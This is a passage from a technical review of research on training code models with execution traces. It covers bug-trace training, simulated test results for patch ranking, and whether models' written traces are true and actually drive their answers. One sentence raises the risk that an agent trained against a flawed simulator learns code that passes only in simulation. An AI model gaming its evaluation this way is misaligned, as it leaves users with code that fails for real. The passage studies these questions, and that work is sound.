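| Bug traces, no reasoning | 80.0% | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| None, with reasoning | 85.4% | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| Bug traces, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

The main claim is that training on bug traces, combined with reasoning, raises detection of violations by 17.9 points, from 49.4% to 67.3%. The overall gain is much smaller, at 2.7 points over the untrained model without reasoning and 6 points over the untrained model with reasoning.

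The control in the second row uses the same 3,208 C files without their traces. It makes the model worse, so seeing more C code doesn't explain the gain. But the main results include this control only without reasoning, and the comparison with reasoning switched on matters most. Without reasoning, the bug traces don't help overall either. The model finds more violations but also raises more false alarms, and its average drops from 70.1% to 68.4%. This may be because it learned to expect bugs, since every program it trained on had one.

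There is better evidence that the trained model can distinguish programs where the property holds from those where it doesn't when it uses reasoning. It ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 13.4% of the tasks, which the researchers counted as wrong. Among its finished answers, it was right on 90.8% of the programs where the property holds and 77.1% of the others, compared with 91.2% and 50.8% for the untrained model without reasoning. Leaving out the unfinished answers probably makes the trained model look somewhat better than it is, because those tasks may be harder. The gains also extend to properties that Soteria doesn't check, such as whether two parts of a program can interfere with each other by using the same data at once.

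The trace format mattered here too, but its effect was the opposite of what the Python studies found. Soteria's traces come as web pages with nested sections. Training on prose summaries of them left the model unable to give a usable verdict on 62% of the tasks, so its low score reflects a failure to finish answers more than poor judgment of code.

Bayer and colleagues also tested large general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the programs where the property holds and 92.0% of the others, without extended reasoning or this kind of training. Symbolic traces may improve a small model with little compute, but nobody has yet shown that they help a strong one.

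### Ranking patches without running them

A model that judges code imperfectly can still save work by choosing what to test first. *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* describes WorldRepair, in which CWM proposes changes to slow Python code and simulates their tests. On 12,847 real performance improvements from public projects, WorldRepair ranked the best patch first 77.8% of the time. Its simulated test results matched the real ones in 91.7% of cases, and using them to decide what to run reduced the resources used for testing by 72.1%. About one in twenty of the patches it accepted was wrong (a false discovery rate of 4.9%). The paper recommends using simulation alongside real tests, not in place of them.

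The abstract gives no score for a similar model without trace training, so we can't tell from these figures how much the traces contribute. CWM also learned from recorded repair sessions, which contain many real test results. The 91.7% agreement is less impressive if most of the patches pass their tests, because a model could then score well by always predicting a pass.

The result seems unlikely to carry over to more varied tasks, since even frontier models did only modestly well in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*.

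*SWE-World* (2026) uses predicted results earlier, during agent training. It trains a model on recorded sessions between coding agents and real software projects, then uses that model in place of the projects to train other agents. This avoids having to build a working copy of every project. But if the predictions are systematically wrong, an agent could learn to write code that passes only in the simulation.

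## Does the training remove false steps, or mainly produce more right answers?

Models trained on execution traces predict more outputs correctly and state more variable values and executed lines correctly. Neither result shows whether the steps behind a right answer are now more likely to be true. A model could double its score while the same share of its right answers still included a false step.

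Every run belongs to one of four cases, which the imaginary accounts of `sum_odd([3, 4, 5])` illustrate:

| | Every step true | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3, 3, 8, so 8 | 3, 7, 8, so 8 |
| Wrong answer | 3, 3, 8, so 5 | 3, 7, 12, so 12 |

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 runs right before training and 80 after it. This could happen in very different ways:

| | Before | After, if right answers get truer traces | After, if they don't |
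|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, true trace | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| Right answer, false trace | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of right answers with a false trace | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

In the last column, process accuracy doubles from 20% to 40%, but half of the right answers still come with a false step. So a rise in process accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Settling it would require comparing the share of right answers that come with a false step before and after training, on the same programs and in the same format. Ideally, the comparison would cover only programs that the model gets right both times, because a trained model also solves harder ones, whose longer traces leave more room for mistakes.

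### How often a right answer comes with a false trace

If a wholly true trace always leads to the right answer, anyone can calculate this share from two published figures:

1 − process accuracy / outcome accuracy

For the full format on CRUXEval-O, the figures Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report give 1 − 75.5/78.7, or about 4% (roughly 26 of 630 right answers). For the compact format that enters helper functions, the MBPP figures give 1 − 74.2/80.6, or about 8%. The MBPP percentages fit a test of 93 functions, so the 8% is six of 75 right answers. With a sample this small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

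The assumption can fail if the return value doesn't count as one of the steps. Some true traces could then end in a wrong answer, as with the misreported outputs that Abdollahi and colleagues found, and the formula would underestimate the share. For example, if 1% of all CRUXEval-O runs had a true trace and a wrong answer, the share would be 5.3% instead of 4.1%.

These shares are low, but they describe only trained models. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave just the output, so it has no process accuracy to compare. Asking it for a trace would only partly solve this, because the result would depend heavily on the format. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues asked the untrained model for the state after the next line, it got 26.9% of the variable values right, compared with 80.4% when they asked for the state after the next bytecode instruction. The model was no better at Python in the second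 test, since bytecode instructions mostly operate on the stack, and it got only 5.8% of the stack states right.

Training clearly removes false states when the model predicts one step at a time, but this result doesn't show how many of those states had appeared alongside right answers.

In their 2021 scratchpad work, Nye and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison. They trained versions of one model on increasing amounts of data, and all the versions below wrote traces for the same test problems.

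| Training data | Output right | Whole trace right | Right outputs with a false trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | 24.6% | 6.7% | 73% |
| plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 35.5% | 26.8% | 25% |
| plus competition programs and single lines | 46.0% | 41.9% | 9% |

After training on more traces, the model got more outputs right, and far fewer of its right outputs came with a false trace. This is good evidence that the training does more than produce right answers, but it has two weaknesses. The first version of the model had already seen some traces, and part of the 73% of its right outputs that came with a false trace may reflect mistakes in a format it had barely learned. This share also varies between models. The same formula gives about 31% for CodeExecutor, which Liu and colleagues tested on different programs.

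All these figures are for models that write in trace notation. Nobody has worked out this share for CWM's free reasoning.

### Wrong values behind right outputs

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in general-purpose models. They had seven language models write solutions to 60 programming problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and kept 255 programs that passed the tests, were reasonably complex and differed in wording. Then they recorded execution traces and had five models write 243 questions about values or conditions partway through a run. They told these models to pick the step where a mistake was most likely, such as the last pass of a loop or a calculation with several operators.

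For the output score below, a problem counts only if the model predicts every output correctly, for every version of the program and every test input. The other score is the share of questions about the middle of the run that the model answers correctly.

| Model | Direct answer: outputs | Direct answer: middle of run | Step by step: outputs | Step by step: middle of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
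| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8% | 27.7% | 51.6% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0% | 62.9% | 34.1% | 63.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3 | 5.5% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 18.9% |

Gao and colleagues call the mismatch "superficial execution". Their main example is GPT-5, which scored 84.6% on outputs but 19.0% on questions about the middle of the run. That example is weaker than it looks. Claude 3.7 answered 62% of those mid-run questions correctly, although it was far worse at outputs. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 and o3 are so much worse at tracking what happens inside a loop, so their low scores may come partly from how they respond to the direct prompt. When GPT-5 works step by step, the gap between its two scores shrinks from 66 points to 23.

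In the step-by-step results, GPT-5 got every output right for 87.9% of the problems, but answered all the questions about intermediate steps correctly for only 26.4%. So for at least 61.5% of the problems, it predicted every output correctly but got at least one intermediate step wrong. Each problem has about four deliberately difficult questions, so missing one is easy.

The questions may be at fault in some cases too. When working step by step, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on them, although their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. One explanation is that about a third of the questions are unclear or have a wrong answer key. A sample question in the instructions to the question writers suggests how this could happen. It gives the row [10, -1, 5] and asks for a running total just after the loop stops at the -1. The expected answer is 16, because earlier rows had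 already brought the total to 6, but the wording could easily lead a reader to answer 10. Five experts did check the questions, and their review of the whole benchmark took about 110 hours. (The output scores also fit a set of 91 problems, not the 60 that the paper describes.)

As in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the models answered each question separately, so they didn't necessarily write the false value while working out the right output. None of the eight models is described as trained on execution traces. The study shows that models without such training often give right outputs but wrong answers about the run, but it doesn't show how much training would change that. ExecVerify's results suggest that it could, at least for familiar kinds of questions, since its white-box reward raised path accuracy ten times as much as output accuracy.

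Gao and colleagues also found that models tend to predict outputs best for programs written by models from the same company. An interpreter gives the same output for equivalent programs however they are written, so some of the models' right answers must depend on the code looking familiar.

### Does the answer follow the written trace?

A trace can be entirely true without affecting the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested for causal faithfulness by editing the traces that models had written and checking whether the answers changed to match.

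One of their examples is a function that adds 1 to its input, stores the result in `y` and returns `y * 2`. For the input 3, the model correctly writes `y = 4` and answers 8. The researchers then change `y = 4` to `y = 7` in the trace, put the altered trace at the start of the model's reply and have the model add only the final answer. The model answers 14 if it works from the trace, or 8 again if it works from the code and the original input.

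When the model's own trace was wrong, it was replaced with the true one. For example, a function converts "hi" to upper case and adds an exclamation mark, but the model's trace leaves "hi" in lower case. With the corrected trace, the answer should change from "hi!" to "HI!".

The test used 788 CRUXEval functions and twelve models, with reasoning mode switched off for the Qwen3 models. A program worked out which answer each trace implied. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

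| Model | Answer right | Answer fits the model's own trace | Answers fit both the original and the edited trace | Of the answers that fit at first, share that follow the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 74% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 66% | 24% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 55% | 30% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 60% | 43% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 22% | 69% |

After an edit, Qwen3-235B usually gives an answer that the new trace doesn't support, although it looks like the most faithful model when judged only by the traces it wrote itself. On average across all twelve models, the answer fits the original trace 46% of the time and both traces 23% of the time.

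This could happen for two reasons. The model may answer from the code without using the trace, or it may try to use the trace and get the last calculation wrong. Llama 3.1 8B must often get that calculation wrong, since most of its answers don't fit its own traces.

To separate the two, Somov and colleagues had models pass the trace to a tool that calculated the answer. The gap between the two scores then fell below 3 points in most cases across the study's four tasks. They conclude that the gap comes largely from calculation, but also that capable models had been bypassing the trace on CRUXEval. The tool experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that only has to copy a trace neither calculates anything nor has a chance to answer from the code.

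Qwen3-235B's scores without the tool are more informative. The model can usually get from its own trace to the matching answer, and changing one value in the trace shouldn't make that last calculation much harder. So it probably answers from the code in most cases.

That choice may be reasonable, because the standard prompt doesn't mention that anyone might have changed the trace, and `y = 7` contradicts the code. But when the researchers told the models to treat the trace as the most reliable source, the share of answers that fit both traces stayed at 30% for Qwen3-8B and rose only from 22% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

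Training had a larger effect. Somov and colleagues trained these two models to prefer answers that follow an edited trace over answers that ignore it. On CRUXEval, the share rose from 30% to 37% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 34% for Llama, though Llama's results varied widely over three training runs. SFT on real execution traces doesn't teach this preference, because the trace always agrees with the code. A model can reduce its loss equally well by reading a value from the last state or by working it out again from the program.

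The models also followed altered values more often than they followed corrections. This comparison isn't quite fair, because only runs with a wrong trace received a correction, and the programs in those runs were presumably harder.

How much a model relies on its written steps seems to depend on whether it has another way to reach the answer. In one of the other tasks, the model fills in a checklist for a student's chemistry answer and then adds up the marks. The total is hard to guess without the checklist, and Qwen3-235B's answers fit both versions 70% of the time. CRUXEval's functions are short enough that a strong model can answer many of them directly, so it can easily ignore the trace. Rahmani's permutation programs are much harder to answer without working through the steps, and there CWM's answers did change when it received the correct lines.

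The study doesn't describe any of the twelve models as trained on execution traces, so it doesn't show whether Execution Tuning or CWM's mid-training makes a model rely more on its traces.

### Are true traces needed for the gain?

Writing a trace could help a model even if the trace is wrong, for example because the extra text allows more computation before the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Their program printed a cell's coordinates and both distances whenever the search added the cell to its list of cells to explore or finished with it. These lines are a kind of execution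 trace, though they record one algorithm's search steps rather than the variables after each line of code.

For some models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each training example contained a maze, a search through a different maze and the right path for the first one. These models found paths about as well as those trained on matching traces, and did better on kinds of mazes they hadn't seen in training. The models trained on matching traces also sometimes wrote an invalid search before a right path. When Valmeekam and colleagues continued the training with GRPO and rewarded only the path, the models found more right paths, but their traces did not consistently become more valid and sometimes became less valid.

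*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues from results like these that people should stop calling such text "reasoning traces". The paper accepts that the text improves a model's answers, and suggests that it may act as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. It objects to reading the text as an account of how the model reached its answer.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a later study which shares some researchers with the maze work, reports more mixed results. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on computer-generated arithmetic problems. One problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and facts about their organs, and asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. The trace defines one quantity per sentence and calculates it from earlier ones. All calculations keep only the remainder after division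 by 23, so every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the tests went up to 23. The researchers trained separate models on true traces, on traces from other problems, on partly shuffled traces and on no traces at all. In the shuffled versions, the first part of each trace contains the right words and numbers in random order, and the rest is intact. These are the shares of right answers:

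| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Traces from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

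A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying by 0 anywhere in a problem tends to make the final result 0.

Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on swapped traces still answers 82% of ordinary problems correctly, although every trace it writes belongs to another problem. The model trained without traces answers 87.6% correctly, so the swapped traces didn't help, and both models probably answer the short problems without relying on a trace. On problems with 15 or more operations, the model trained on true traces does far better than both.

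The shuffled traces show that a trace doesn't have to be valid throughout to be useful. A model trained on traces with the first 10% of sentences shuffled never writes a trace that passes the researchers' check, but it does as well as the model trained on true traces. But most of each training trace is still true, and even the shuffled part contains the right names and values. As the researchers shuffle more of each trace, the gain on hard problems disappears.

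It is unclear why swapped traces work for mazes but not for arithmetic. One possible reason is that a path through a maze is a list of moves, which a model can work out gradually as it writes, while the arithmetic answer is one number, which the model has to work out before writing it. If this is right, predicting the output of a function is usually more like the arithmetic, since functions such as `sum_odd` also return one number.

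### Right answers with invalid traces in arithmetic

The same arithmetic study measured how often a right answer came with an invalid trace. These figures are for the model trained only on true traces:

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

So a model trained only on true traces can still produce false ones, and a right answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer than those in training.

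Not all of the 750 traces contain a false value. The checking program couldn't parse 352 of them, and in 377 a step used the wrong quantities. Two quantities can have the same value, so a step can use the wrong one and still get the right result. Similarly, the narration of `sum_odd` correctly keeps the total at 3 but gives the wrong reason, that "4 is smaller than 5".

Luck also explains some of these right answers. The test had 4,096 problems of this length, and the model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 1,626. On the other 2,470, it gave a right answer with an invalid trace 750 times, or 30%, about twice the rate of always answering 0.

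Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether a trace with no unnecessary calculations is a sign of planning. Their model was trained on traces that calculate only the quantities a question needs, and it normally does the same. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence that it plans ahead. When Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the traces it produced for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the original model sometimes calculated quantities that only the old question needed. So some features that make a trace look like careful reasoning come from the training text.

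### How far these results carry over to code

The maze and arithmetic models are tiny, and each learned a single artificial task from scratch. Execution Tuning starts from a model with 8 billion parameters that has already learned a good deal of Python. A* is also one fixed program run on different mazes, whereas a model that predicts execution traces is given a new program each time. A pattern learned from typical mazes might be enough for the maze task, but it would help less with unfamiliar code.

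Some of the findings seem to apply to code. The figures for Execution Tuning confirm that a model trained only on true execution traces can reach a right answer through a false trace. But the steep rise in such cases with length has not appeared in code. On the longer MBPP runs, the full format produced no right answers with a false trace, and the plain compact format produced one in 72. These runs may not have been much longer than those in training, so the test is less severe than the arithmetic one.

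The maze result for reinforcement learning applies less well to code. When Tang and colleagues rewarded a code model only for correct final answers, the model also got better at answering separate questions about intermediate states. This is evidence against the idea that such rewards leave a model's understanding of the steps unchanged, though it doesn't prove that the model's written reasoning became more accurate.

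None of the code studies covered so far has an equivalent test of swapped traces. SemCoder's success with flawed monologues suggests that training text for code doesn't have to be perfect, but it doesn't show that traces from unrelated programs would work as well.

A defender of trace training could reply that the doubts about mazes and arithmetic don't apply to traces in the interpreter's format, because a program can check every state in such a trace and the answer is the trace's last value. On this view, the model necessarily uses the trace.

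A model's predicted trace can be checked against an actual run of the program, which is an advantage over reasoning in prose. But running the program also gives the user the answer, so the check is more useful for measuring and training a model than for someone who relies on the model because they can't run the code.

The model may copy its answer from the last state, but the format doesn't force it to derive that state from the one before. Even in the dynamic format, the model still has the code and the original call in its context, which may be enough to predict the last state of a short function directly.

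The reply is much stronger for long runs. On the binary counter, the next-line dynamic version solved far more inputs than the version that answers directly. Extra text can't explain this difference, because the dynamic version keeps nothing from earlier steps except the current state. If a model can't get the answer from the code and the call alone, it must be using the states it writes.
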